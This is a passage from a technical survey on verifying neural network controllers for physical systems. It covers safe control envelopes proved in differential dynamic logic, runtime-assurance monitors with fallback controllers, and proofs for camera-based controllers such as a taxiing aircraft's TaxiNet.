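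In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) learn the plant from data and prove a theorem about the stability of the real system. Any such theorem needs an assumption about how the plant behaves between the measured points. According to Yang and colleagues, this method has handled only two-dimensional systems.

The guarantee depends just as much on the sensor model. Yang and colleagues allow the observer to start with a wrong estimate, but they assume that the lidar measurements are free of noise. A discrete-time certificate also covers only the sampling instants, not the time between them.

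The number of state variables is a harder limit. Yang and colleagues reached eight, with quadrotor controllers of only 16 hidden neurons, and acknowledge that dimension remains an obstacle. As in reachability analysis, splitting a region into boxes takes much more computation as the dimension grows. Certificates are at no particular disadvantage, though, because the largest plant in the yearly competition is also low-dimensional, with 12 state variables, enough to describe a rigid drone.

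Certified regions are also smaller than the true ones. Dai and colleagues simulated pendulums that started outside the certified region, and even outside the checked box, and all converged. Better conditions and certified training have narrowed this gap, and *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports less conservative regions than standard analytical methods give. Region sizes are hard to compare across studies because torque limits differ. The earlier neural pendulum studies allowed a motor torque of about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, which makes a large region easy to achieve. Yang and colleagues allowed a third of that holding torque for their angle-only pendulum.

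A small certified region can still be useful, because it does not have to contain every starting state and the property may still hold for states outside it. If a forward analysis shows that all trajectories are inside the region after 50 steps, the certificate covers every step from then on.

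## Safe control envelopes and fallback controllers

A certificate for a trained network holds only for that network, so engineers who retrain it have to repeat the proof. They can instead verify a control envelope, which assigns to each state the set of commands that leave the system able to stay safe. Any controller that always picks from this set is safe, whether it is a neural network, a hand-written program or a person.

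### A car that must stop before a point

Suppose a car at position $x$ moves at speed $v$ and must not pass the point $m$. It can brake at $b$ and accelerate at up to $A$, and its controller chooses a new command every $T$ seconds. Full braking stops the car within a distance of $v^2/2b$, so it can still stop in time if

$$v^2 \le 2b(m-x).$$

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such a safe set from the larger set of states that currently break no rule. In its example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. The paper calls the largest safe set that any controller can achieve the viability kernel. For the car, the inequality describes exactly this set, because no command stops the car sooner than full braking. For more complicated plants, engineers can approximate the kernel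 with the Hamilton-Jacobi method.

A command $a$ belongs to the envelope if the car can still stop after following it for a whole period. By then the speed is $v + aT$ and the car has travelled $vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$. Inserting both into the inequality gives

$$2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (a+b)(aT^2 + 2Tv).$$

Setting $a = A$ gives the condition for full acceleration. With $a = -b$ the last term is zero, so the car may brake fully anywhere in the safe set. As long as the car keeps moving forwards, the right-hand side grows with $T$, so a command that satisfies the condition for the whole period also satisfies it for every shorter time. A command that would stop the car within the period needs a separate case.

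For a car at 30 m/s with $b$ = 6 m/s², $A$ = 2 m/s² and $T$ = 0.1 s, the envelope looks like this:

| Distance to $m$ | Commands in the envelope |
|---|---|
| Under 75 m | None; the car can no longer stop in time |
| 75 m | Full braking only |
| 77 m | Braking at about 2 m/s² or harder |
| 78 m | Braking or coasting |
| 79.0 m or more | Every command, including full acceleration |

With a period of 1 s, the car may coast only from 105 m and accelerate fully only from 116 m.

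### A proof for unlimited time

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for proving claims about hybrid systems. It describes a system as a hybrid program, which can contain both ordinary program steps and differential equations. Writing $C$ for the condition for full acceleration, the car becomes

$$\bigl(\,(a := -b \;\cup\; (?C;\; a := A));\;\; t := 0;\;\; \{x' = v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1 \;\&\; v \ge 0 \wedge t \le T\}\,\bigr)^{*}$$

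The symbol $\cup$ means a choice, here between braking and accelerating. The question mark tests $C$, so the program can accelerate only if $C$ is true. The part in braces lets the car move for at most $T$ seconds, and the star repeats everything any number of times.

In dL, $[\alpha]\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ holds after every possible run of the program $\alpha$. The safety claim for the car is

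$$v^2 \le 2b(m-x) \;\to\; [\,\text{car}\,]\; x \le m .$$

Its proof uses the inequality on the left as an invariant and has three parts:

1. The invariant holds at the start, by assumption.
2. The invariant implies $x \le m$, because $v^2$ is never negative.
3. One round of the loop preserves the invariant. Under full braking, $v^2 + 2bx$ changes at the rate $-2bv + 2bv = 0$, so both sides of the inequality shrink by the same amount. Under acceleration, $C$ guarantees that the inequality still holds at the end of the period and at every moment before.

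By induction, the car never passes $m$. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can check such a proof step by step. The proof treats $b$, $A$ and $T$ as symbols, so it covers all their positive values. It computes no trajectories, so it has no approximation error. It also does not specify when the car brakes or accelerates, so it covers every controller that follows the rule. The hard part is finding the envelope and the invariant, which takes expert work for most plants, although researchers have automated some of it.

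### Checking a network against an envelope

An open-loop property can be enough to make a closed loop safe if it comes from an envelope, because the proof of the envelope has already dealt with the physics. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE:

1. Prove in dL that an envelope is safe, using an invariant.
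2. Use a technique called ModelPlex to derive a formula that is true only for combinations of state and command that the envelope permits.
3. Have a network verifier search the invariant for a state in which the network's command makes the formula false.
4. If no such state exists, the loop with the network in control is safe for unlimited time.

The property is still stricter than necessary, because a network fails the check if it breaks the rule in a state it would never reach.

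Step 3 needs a special verifier because the formula contains products such as $v^2$ and many combinations of "and" and "or", while ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight segments, as OVERT does, and divide the problem into linear pieces. Because the segments do not fit the curve exactly, a counterexample to a linear piece may not violate the original formula. But a ReLU network is linear in a region around each counterexample, so an exact solver can check the original formula there using only the network's few inputs. This makes the method complete as well as sound for ReLU networks.

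The researchers first tried it on cruise control. The envelope is almost the same as for the car above, with the gap to the lead car in place of $m - x$ and the closing speed in place of $v$. Their tool, N³V, took between 47 and 300 seconds per analysis. It found that a network with four layers of 64 neurons chose an unsafe command for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. After two more rounds of training, in which about 13% of the runs began in the unsafe regions, the tool could certify the network everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 and very low relative speeds. The researchers suggest leaving control to an emergency brake in that region.

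They also ran four tools that compute reachable sets on 0.009% of the same states. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show safety for 0.1 s, a single control period. N³V took 124 seconds to certify the retrained network over an unlimited time horizon. The comparison somewhat favors N³V, because the other tools did not have a ready-made invariant.

The cruise-control theorem covers unlimited time, but it assumes that the lead car drives at constant speed, so it does not cover a lead car that brakes. It also allows the cars' relative acceleration to reach 100 in either direction. If the units are metres and seconds, this is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far more than any road car can reach.

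The second case study was vertical collision avoidance. Jeannin and colleagues had already used dL to prove an envelope for ACAS X and found that the original design was unsafe. Teuber and colleagues checked neural networks for VerticalCAS against this envelope. They covered every intruder in level flight within 8,000 ft vertically and between 6 and 40 seconds from a possible collision, but left out "clear of conflict" advisories. Of the eight networks, the two used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six failed, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs for each. In one example, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network orders a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

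The system is not safe just because two of its eight networks are, since one of the other six may give the next advisory. When the researchers also sampled encounters in which the intruder climbs or descends, they found failures in those two networks as well. These failures do not necessarily contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS. Their proof covers only the states that an encounter can lead to, whereas the envelope check covers every state in the invariant.

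The third case study, a Zeppelin steering around obstacles in gusty wind, shows why such a proof can be worth the effort. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew 30,000 test steps without a crash. The verifier then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. Both training and testing used uniformly random gusts, which almost never form the dangerous sequences.

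The largest networks verified this way have 270 neurons. For anything much larger, engineers have to enforce the envelope while the system is running.

### Enforcing the envelope at run time

ModelPlex formulas were designed as monitors. In every control period, a small on-board program inserts the current state and the proposed command into the formula. If the result is false, the program discards the command and brakes. The same formula can also serve as a property to prove in advance. Run-time enforcement works for a network of any size because it does not require analysing the network. Fulton and Platzer's Justified Speculative Control uses dL in this way and treats the learned controller as a black box.

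Researchers call the general idea runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a filter that takes the state and the desired command and returns a safe command as close as possible to the desired one. Suppose the car is 77 m from $m$ at 30 m/s and the network wants to accelerate. The filter would brake at about 2 m/s², the nearest command in the envelope, while a simple switch to emergency braking would brake at 6 m/s². Engineers can also use the filter during training, where it is often called a shield, so the network can learn by trial and error without causing accidents.

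According to Hobbs and colleagues, a more complex main controller does not make the filter harder to verify, and engineers do not have to verify the filter again when they change that controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between an untrusted high-performance controller and a simple, trusted fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* and other recent work apply this older design to neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to engineers who wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while it was running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the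 fallback only has to keep the system safe, so it does not have to do the same job as the controller it replaces.

The monitor must switch early enough for the fallback to succeed. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, gives an exact rule for when to switch. Its monitor runs every $\Delta$ seconds. Let $S$ be a set of safe states and $S'$ a smaller set inside it.

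- If the network is in control and some sequence of commands could take the system out of $S$ within $2\Delta$, the monitor switches to the fallback.
- If the fallback is in control and the state is in $S'$, the monitor gives control back to the network.

The rule covers the next two periods because the monitor cannot intervene between checks. If no commands can take the system out of $S$ within $2\Delta$, the network can safely continue until the next check. At that check, the system still cannot leave $S$ for at least another $\Delta$, which gives the fallback time to take over.

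Desai and colleagues prove that a system that starts in $S$ under the fallback's control never leaves $S$ if three conditions hold. Both controllers must run at least once every $\Delta$ seconds. The fallback must keep the system in $S$ forever from any state in $S$. No sequence of commands can take the system from $S'$ out of $S$ within $2\Delta$. A fourth condition, that the fallback eventually brings the system into $S'$ and keeps it there for at least $\Delta$, ensures that the network gets control back. Checking these conditions requires knowing the range of commands the network can give, but not how it computes them.

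For the car at 30 m/s with $\Delta$ = 0.1 s, the worst case is full acceleration for 0.2 s, so the monitor switches to braking at about 83 m. A monitor that checks each proposed command could wait until 79 m, and even then would forbid only full acceleration. The first monitor switches 4 m earlier because it ignores the network's proposed command.

The monitor must quickly determine which states the system could reach next. Some designs compute these reachable sets on board, while others look up sets computed in advance. A monitor can also use a learned barrier function to determine when to override a command, but *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that an unverified function gives no guarantee.

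### SOTER's drones

Desai and colleagues tested their framework on a drone that patrols a small city. They gave it three monitors with fallbacks, one each for following a path, planning a path and managing the battery. The battery monitor starts a landing when the charge might no longer be enough to land after another $2\Delta$ of flying that drains the battery as fast as possible. The buildings and other obstacles stood still at known positions, and there was no wind.

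On a test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller, which could let it hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds with both controllers and the monitor. Runtime assurance kept most of the untrusted controller's speed advantage.

The drone then flew about 1,500 km in 104 hours of simulation. The untrusted controllers were in control for more than 96% of the time, and the fallbacks prevented 109 potential failures. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each case, the monitor had triggered the switch but the computer did not run the fallback in time. If the 109 prevented failures are counted separately from these crashes, the fallback came too late in about a quarter of the dangerous situations.

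The crashes do not refute the theorem, because the test system was violating the theorem's timing condition when they happened. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, to prevent such crashes, but they did not test this. Their claim that the drone was safe therefore assumes timing that their test system did not provide.

### Ground collisions, taxiing and drones

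The US Air Force uses runtime assurance on fighter aircraft, with a human as the untrusted controller. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, predicts that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved an F-16 student pilot over Arizona in May 2016, less than two years after the Air Force began installing it. The pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, without effect. Auto-GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

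For drones, the standards organisation ASTM has published F3269, which describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function with monitors and a fallback. Cofer (2020) writes in the slides *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the long-term goal is to convince the FAA that such an architecture is sufficient. Manufacturers could then improve the complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified.

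Cofer and his team at Collins Aerospace built this kind of architecture for an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means, one from GPS, one from edges and patterns in camera images, and one from inertial sensors. A selector picks the most reliable estimate, and a second component then orders normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

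To test the monitors, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both demonstrations and kept the aircraft safe. The slides give no number of runs or failure rate, so they show that the architecture can work but not how reliably. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a similar system that the team later built for avoiding other aircraft. The system predicts where a neural planner's route and a backup planner's route would lead and chooses between them. Its tests included a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network.

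### When there is no safe fallback

Guarantees of this kind hold only if the system starts in a state from which the fallback can succeed. If the car is 60 m from $m$ at 30 m/s, it will still pass $m$ at about 13 m/s under full braking. Braking is the best action available, but no monitor can make the car safe from that state. The steepest descents in the VerticalCAS benchmark are also unrecoverable, because even the strongest permitted climb comes too late.

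Many systems also lack a simple action that is always safe. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight cannot, and a taxiing aircraft that stops on a runway may block another that is landing. Other vehicles make the problem harder, because a car that brakes hard to protect itself may be hit by the car behind. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a Distributed Simplex Architecture in which every vehicle or robot has its own monitor, and notes that its designers have to reason about interactions between all the controllers.

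Cofer also questions whether the monitor and the fallback can be simpler to verify than the network. For the car they can, because the monitor is one inequality and the fallback is a brake. For the taxiing aircraft this is less obvious, because the monitors have to find the centreline, which is also the network's task. If they could do this perfectly, the aircraft would not need the network. The architecture makes sense only if keeping an aircraft on the runway requires less precision than steering it well. That seems plausible for taxiing, but engineers have to establish it separately for each application.

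### When the monitor trusts a faulty sensor

A monitor relies on sensor readings, so a sensor error can make it permit an unsafe action. Suppose the car's sensor overstates the distance to $m$ by 5 m. When the true distance is 74 m, the monitor reads 79 m and permits full acceleration. After 0.1 s the car needs 76 m to stop but has only 71 m, so it passes $m$ by 5 m even though the monitor and the brakes work as designed.

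If engineers know a limit on the error, they can subtract it from every reading. With a possible error of 5 m, the car may accelerate fully only when the reading is at least 84 m. SOTER assumes that trusted components measure the drone's state to within known bounds, so the proof does not cover a sensor whose error exceeds them.

Using different sensors provides some protection, but only if they fail independently. In the taxiing aircraft, glare could mislead both the neural network and the vision monitor, because both use camera images. The inertial monitor starts from an estimate by the GPS or vision monitor, so it inherits any error in that estimate. The GPS monitor also uses the vision monitor to help reset its position. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of drones whose runtime assurance works independently of the unassured autopilot. This independence protects the monitor from faults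 in the autopilot, but not from faults in a sensor they share.

The monitor depends on its model of the plant in the same way. On a road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 150 m to stop from 30 m/s, twice the distance the envelope assumes.

### When the fallback does most of the driving

A monitor can keep a system safe but leave the network with little control. For example, suppose the car under SOTER's rule has a network that always accelerates and regains control as soon as the rule permits. At 83 m and 30 m/s, the car just passes the check, and the network accelerates for 0.1 s. The fallback then brakes for about 2.5 s, until the car has slowed to 15 m/s and the check passes again. The network accelerates for another 0.1 s, and the fallback brakes until the speed has roughly halved again. The car never passes $m$, but the fallback is in control nearly all the time.

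SOTER's theorem does not rule out frequent switching between the network and the fallback, because it guarantees the network only one monitoring period in control at a time. Engineers can require a larger safety margin before the network regains control, which reduces switching but keeps the slower fallback in control for longer. A longer monitoring period also makes the system switch to the fallback while it is further from danger. Desai and colleagues let the programmer choose both the margin and the period.

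A better network solves the problem more directly. If it starts to brake gently at 100 m, it never triggers the fallback. Training with the envelope in place can encourage this. So can starting extra training runs in the states where the network breaks the rule, which is how the cruise-control network was repaired.

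## Loops that depend on camera images

In most of the proofs so far, the controller receives a few numbers, such as a distance and a speed. A camera gives it an image, which depends on much more than the state of the plant. Two pictures taken from the same spot on a runway look different if it has rained in between.

### The missing set of images

Let $P(x,e)$ be the image that the camera records in state $x$ when the surroundings are $e$. The surroundings include the light, the weather, the paint on the ground and anything else in view. A proof needs the set of all images that each state can produce,

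$$I(x) = \{P(x,e) : e \in E\},$$

where $E$ contains all the surroundings in which the system is meant to operate. With this set, a tool could bound the network's commands and move the plant forward as before. But no equation gives $P$, and nobody can list the members of $E$. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. Any driver understands this requirement, but no formula determines which arrays of pixels show a car at five metres. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also know of no established way to model the images that a system might meet.

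A requirement for the whole system is much easier to write down than one stated in terms of pixels. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that a lane is hard to define by pixel brightness, but staying in the lane is a simple condition on the vehicle's position.

A tool cannot avoid the problem by allowing every possible image. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels gives the network 128 inputs, and some combinations of pixel values would make it steer hard in the wrong direction. Splitting the input ranges does not help, because halving the range of every pixel gives $2^{128}$ pieces, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If the tool leaves out images that can occur, the proof is unsound.

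### Robustness to pixel noise is a different property

Network verifiers can often prove that small changes to an image have little effect on the output. For a given image $o_0$, they show that

$$\|o - o_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |N(o) - N(o_0)| \le \delta ,$$

which means that the output moves by at most $\delta$ if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

A robust network's output can still be wrong. A network that reports "on the centreline" for every image is perfectly robust, but it would let an aircraft roll off the runway. The robustness property also covers only images close to $o_0$. If a white line on dark asphalt moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels change from white to black, which is the largest change possible. A value of $\varepsilon$ large enough to allow that shift would allow every other image too.

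Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) make a related objection in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. A separate limit on each pixel does not capture many real effects, which change an image in only a few ways but change many pixels together.

### TaxiNet

Researchers use the name TaxiNet for networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's position on the runway from camera images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, analysed such a network for a Cessna 208B with a camera on its right wing. (Their first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.)

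The state consists of the distance $p$ from the centreline and the heading error $\theta$. The network estimates both, and a simple rule turns the estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ into a steering angle $\phi$:

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi, \qquad \phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta .$$

The aircraft moves at $v$ = 5 m/s, and its front and back wheels are $L$ = 5 m apart. The steering rule uses metres and degrees. The runway extends 10 m to each side of the centreline.

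The rule shows how large an error the loop can tolerate. If the network always overstates $p$ by $e_p$ metres and $\theta$ by $e_\theta$ degrees, the aircraft settles where the steering angle is zero, $e_p + 0.59\,e_\theta$ metres from the centreline on the side where $p$ is negative. With constant errors of 5 m and 9°, it ends up just off the runway. A single bad image does less harm. If the controller updates once per second and one command is wrong by 20°, an aircraft on the centreline drifts about 3 m before it returns.

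The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane. Katz and colleagues cropped each one, reduced it to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels and shifted its brightness to a fixed average.

### An image generator in the loop

One solution is to train a second network to produce the images. In a conditional generative adversarial network, a generator turns a state and a few random numbers, called latent variables, into an image. A discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies.

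Katz and colleagues trained a generator $G$ on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200 m stretch of runway. Its two latent variables represent differences between images that the state does not determine, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. Connecting $G$ to the controller's network gives $N(G(x,z))$, which has four inputs instead of 128. To suit the verifier, they replaced their first generator with a smaller ReLU network that imitates it.

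They then tracked 16,384 cells of states using a method like Julian and Kochenderfer's, allowing every latent value in each cell. This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft started near an edge and pointed outwards, probably because it had no room left to turn. For heading errors of up to 10°, the reachable set shrank within 16 s to a small region around the centreline and stayed there.

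The theorem covers only the images that $G$ can produce. It may not cover even the training images, because $G$ is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly. To measure how close $G$ comes, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. This check revealed that another generator they had trained produced only views between the dashes. A proof with that generator would have been valid, and probably easier because it had fewer images to cover, but it would not have applied to views of the dashes. The guarantee for $G$ might not hold on a wet runway at dusk or on one with a fresh skid mark. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

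Cai and colleagues made the method more precise. The original calculation had the dependency problem because it combined every state in a cell with every command possible there. It also rounded the result up to whole cells after each step. Their first improvement, composition, treats the generator, the controller and the plant as one function. α,β-CROWN failed on this function because its first rough bounds allowed the steering angle to reach 90°, where the tangent is infinite. nnenum, an exact tool based on star sets, succeeded. Their second improvement, unrolling, joins several control periods into one calculation, so it rounds less often.

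For the taxiing aircraft, the original method ended with an invariant set of 661 cells. Composition reduced it to 383, and unrolling two steps reduced it to 240.

Cai and colleagues also verified an emergency-braking system with much larger images, where rounding was a bigger problem. Each cell was 0.6 m long, but a car moving at less than 0.3 m/s covers at most 1.5 cm in a control period of 0.05 s. Because of rounding, the analysis still lets it enter the next cell each period, so the car can appear to cross the whole 60 m in 100 periods without speeding up. Analyzing one step at a time, the method could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe. Unrolling three steps proved 2,669 safe. Simulations showed that 3,463 were unsafe, which left the 3,868 undecided cells that CLIPPER later worked on.

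Issuing commands at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz also cut the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 3.5%, although the car braked slightly worse. A version with transformer layers, which are common in image recognition, left 7.8% of cells undecided.

These braking results cover a narrow range of images, because each of the four latent variables could vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. Cai and colleagues say that wider ranges would need faster methods, and that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

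### Geometric and rendered scenes

Engineers can sometimes write the image equation themselves. In a pinhole camera model, light travels in straight lines through a single point. If an aircraft points straight down the runway at a distance $p$ to the right of the centreline, a mark on the line $Z$ metres ahead appears

$$\text{column} = -\frac{f\,p}{Z}$$

pixels from the middle of the image, where $f$ describes the camera's lens. With $f$ = 100 pixels and $Z$ = 20 m, moving 0.2 m sideways shifts the mark by one pixel. For all positions between 0 and 0.2 m, the mark must therefore lie in one of two neighbouring columns. A tool can allow those pixels any brightness between asphalt and paint and keep the rest fixed, which encloses all the images that the model permits.

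NNLander-VeriF applies camera geometry to aircraft landing. Abstract rendering extends this approach to computer-rendered scenes by bounding every pixel over a range of camera positions. Estornell and colleagues map states to images using a function that includes geometric disturbances and that a verifier can bound. Existing tools for controllers with numerical inputs can then enclose the reachable states.

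A theorem of this kind can hold for every view of the scene the engineer has described, but it covers only that scene. The pinhole equation has no term for worn paint, snow or low sun reflected off wet asphalt, so the guarantee may fail for an image with any of these. More detailed scenes can include some of these effects, but only if the engineer anticipates them. Katz and colleagues note that an exact mapping from state to image often does not exist in complicated real settings. Geometric models are therefore most convincing for markings of known shape, such as runway lines, under controlled conditions.

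### Error bounds estimated from data

A proof can also leave out the images and describe only the error in the network's estimate:

$$y = g(x) + v ,$$

where $g(x)$ is the true value and $v$ is the error. If a bound on $v$ is known, the forward algorithm can treat the error as a disturbance. The bound has to come from measurements.

Hsieh and colleagues start from the errors that the controller can tolerate. They studied a car that keeps its lane and a robot that drives between rows of corn, both in a simulator. Their method has three steps:

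1. Run the perception network on many images and fit a piecewise linear formula for its average estimate, given the true value.
2. Around this average, find the largest set of estimates with which the controller still keeps the vehicle safe.
3. Measure how often the network's actual estimates fall inside this set.

The proof from step 2 applies only to a vehicle whose estimates always stay in the set. Step 3 measures how often they do, but does not prove that they always will. In some conditions more than 90% of the estimates fell inside the set, but in other parts of the state space the match was poor. If an image produces an estimate outside the set, the proof no longer applies, though this need not cause an accident. Because the set is expressed in metres and degrees, engineers can read it and see which roads or lighting conditions cause trouble. Perception contracts also derive the required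 accuracy from what the loop needs.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, attach a probability to the bound by using conformal prediction. Suppose engineers record $N$ runs and note the largest error in each. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $N+1$ runs. It is therefore at most the $k$-th smallest recorded error with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where

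$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

With 1,500 runs and $\alpha$ = 0.05, $k$ is 1,426. Bounding each time step of a run separately would need far more data. For 90 time steps, the allowed failure probability per step is 0.05/90, and 1,500 runs are too few to give a finite bound at that level.

A single error bound for all states can be very loose, because a network may be much less accurate in some states than in others. Waite and colleagues divide the states into $M$ regions and compute a separate bound for each with failure probability $\alpha/M$, so the probability that any bound fails is at most $\alpha$. A reachability tool then treats these bounds as worst-case limits. A trajectory can leave the computed set only if some error exceeds its bound, so this happens in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs.

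One test of the method used Mountain Car, with a network that estimates the car's position from an image. The controller received the true speed, because a single image does not show speed. With one bound for the whole track, the reachable set grew to a width of 0.939, over half the track's length. With a separate bound for each of seven regions, the greatest width was 0.115, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method whose bounds depend on time, but the calculation took about five times as long.

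In a follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) gave the earlier method more tuning data, and its greatest width fell to 0.177. On a small racing car that uses LiDAR, the two methods produced reachable sets of almost the same total area, 2.456 and 2.469 m².

These theorems apply to new runs that use the same controller and come from the same source as the recorded runs. Engineers who retrain the controller have to collect new data, since the car will visit different states. The bounds for Mountain Car account for the blur in its images because the recorded runs contained the same blur. The researchers present this blur as a test of unfamiliar conditions because the network was not trained on it, but the bounds would not cover a different kind of blur or a dirty lens.

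A 95% probability is also low for a safety claim, because it allows one run in 20 to exceed the bounds. Under the formula, reducing that to one in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded runs, even with a single region.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address the change of surroundings directly. They use data from one environment to build a model with ranges of probabilities, and compute a lower limit on the probability of safety. They then use data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the model still applies there. This gives a nested claim, such as "with 90% confidence, at least 95% of runs are safe". The method shows how much confidence to lose after a known change, but it needs data from the new environment and gives no warning of a change that nobody has sampled.

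### The worst case within a bound

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, make no assumption about how likely an error is. They let the estimate differ from the true state by any error $e$ within fixed limits and look for the most harmful sequence. In discrete time, and without other disturbances, the earlier recursion becomes

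$$V_k(x) = \min\Bigl\{\, d(x),\ \min_{e} V_{k+1}\bigl(f(x, \pi(x+e))\bigr) \Bigr\},$$

where $\pi$ is the rule that turns the estimate into a command. If the value at the starting state is positive, no permitted sequence of errors leads to failure.

The researchers applied this to the taxiing aircraft. Their steering gains, −0.013 and −0.44, match those of Katz and colleagues after conversion to radians. They measured the network's errors on X-Plane test images and chose limits that contained a given fraction of them. An aircraft starting on the centreline was safe for 20 s with limits that contained up to 99.68% of the errors, but could leave the runway with limits that contained 99.7%. This threshold is approximate because the solver's grid points were 0.22 m apart. The researchers found other gains that kept the aircraft safe at 99.7%.

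The theorem covers all errors within the limits, whatever image causes them, but an image in the remaining 0.32% would violate its assumption. If the camera took one image per second and the errors were independent, at least 6% of 20-second runs would contain such an image. Most of these runs would probably end safely, because the worst case requires harmful errors to persist. Random testing, by contrast, can miss the worst case. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 trials of a simulated lunar rover from each starting state on a grid, with random errors, and still missed many states from which the worst errors led to a collision.

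### Is perception the weakest link?

These results support an argument that perception is the weakest part of a closed-loop proof. It has four premises:

1. The proof applies only while every image, or the error it causes, stays within the assumed set.
2. Nobody can derive that set from physical laws, so it has to come from data, a trained generator or a hand-built scene.
3. In use, the camera will record images unlike any of these, and networks may make large errors on them.
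4. Engineers can model the rest of the loop more reliably.

The first premise is true of each theorem but overstates the danger. Hsieh and colleagues argue that physical motion is smooth, so a system can often tolerate an occasional misreading. The 3 m drift after one bad command is an example. But a skid mark or low sun can affect many images in a row, and lasting errors are the ones that take the aircraft off the runway.

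Redundant sensors, like those on the taxiing aircraft with runtime monitors, weaken the first premise further, though less if they share a cause of failure. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 cases, both fail in the same case once in a million if the failures are independent, but about once in 10,000 if one failure in ten has a common cause such as fog.

The second premise is the hardest to justify. Better generators and more data make the assumed set of images more realistic, but the claim that it contains the real images is still empirical.

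The third premise has good support. Manganaris and colleagues list poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot controllers. The usual response is to restrict the operating conditions, for instance to one runway in dry daylight. This removes many difficult images, and engineers can use Hsieh and colleagues' measurements to help choose the restrictions. But "dry daylight" doesn't specify which images the camera will produce, so engineers still need tests to show that the error bound holds under those conditions.

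Some systems can control their own viewing conditions. Lin and colleagues' rover estimates its position from camera images, and in the dark its error grows by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. The researchers computed how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and the rover switched on its headlights before that time ran out. The safety guarantee depends on the error growing no faster than assumed.

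The fourth premise is the least certain because engineers have no equation with measurable coefficients for the images of a runway in all permitted conditions. A verdict can also depend on details of the plant model, such as air drag in the cruise-control example, but engineers can write an equation for drag and measure its coefficient.

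## Contracts between perception, planning and control

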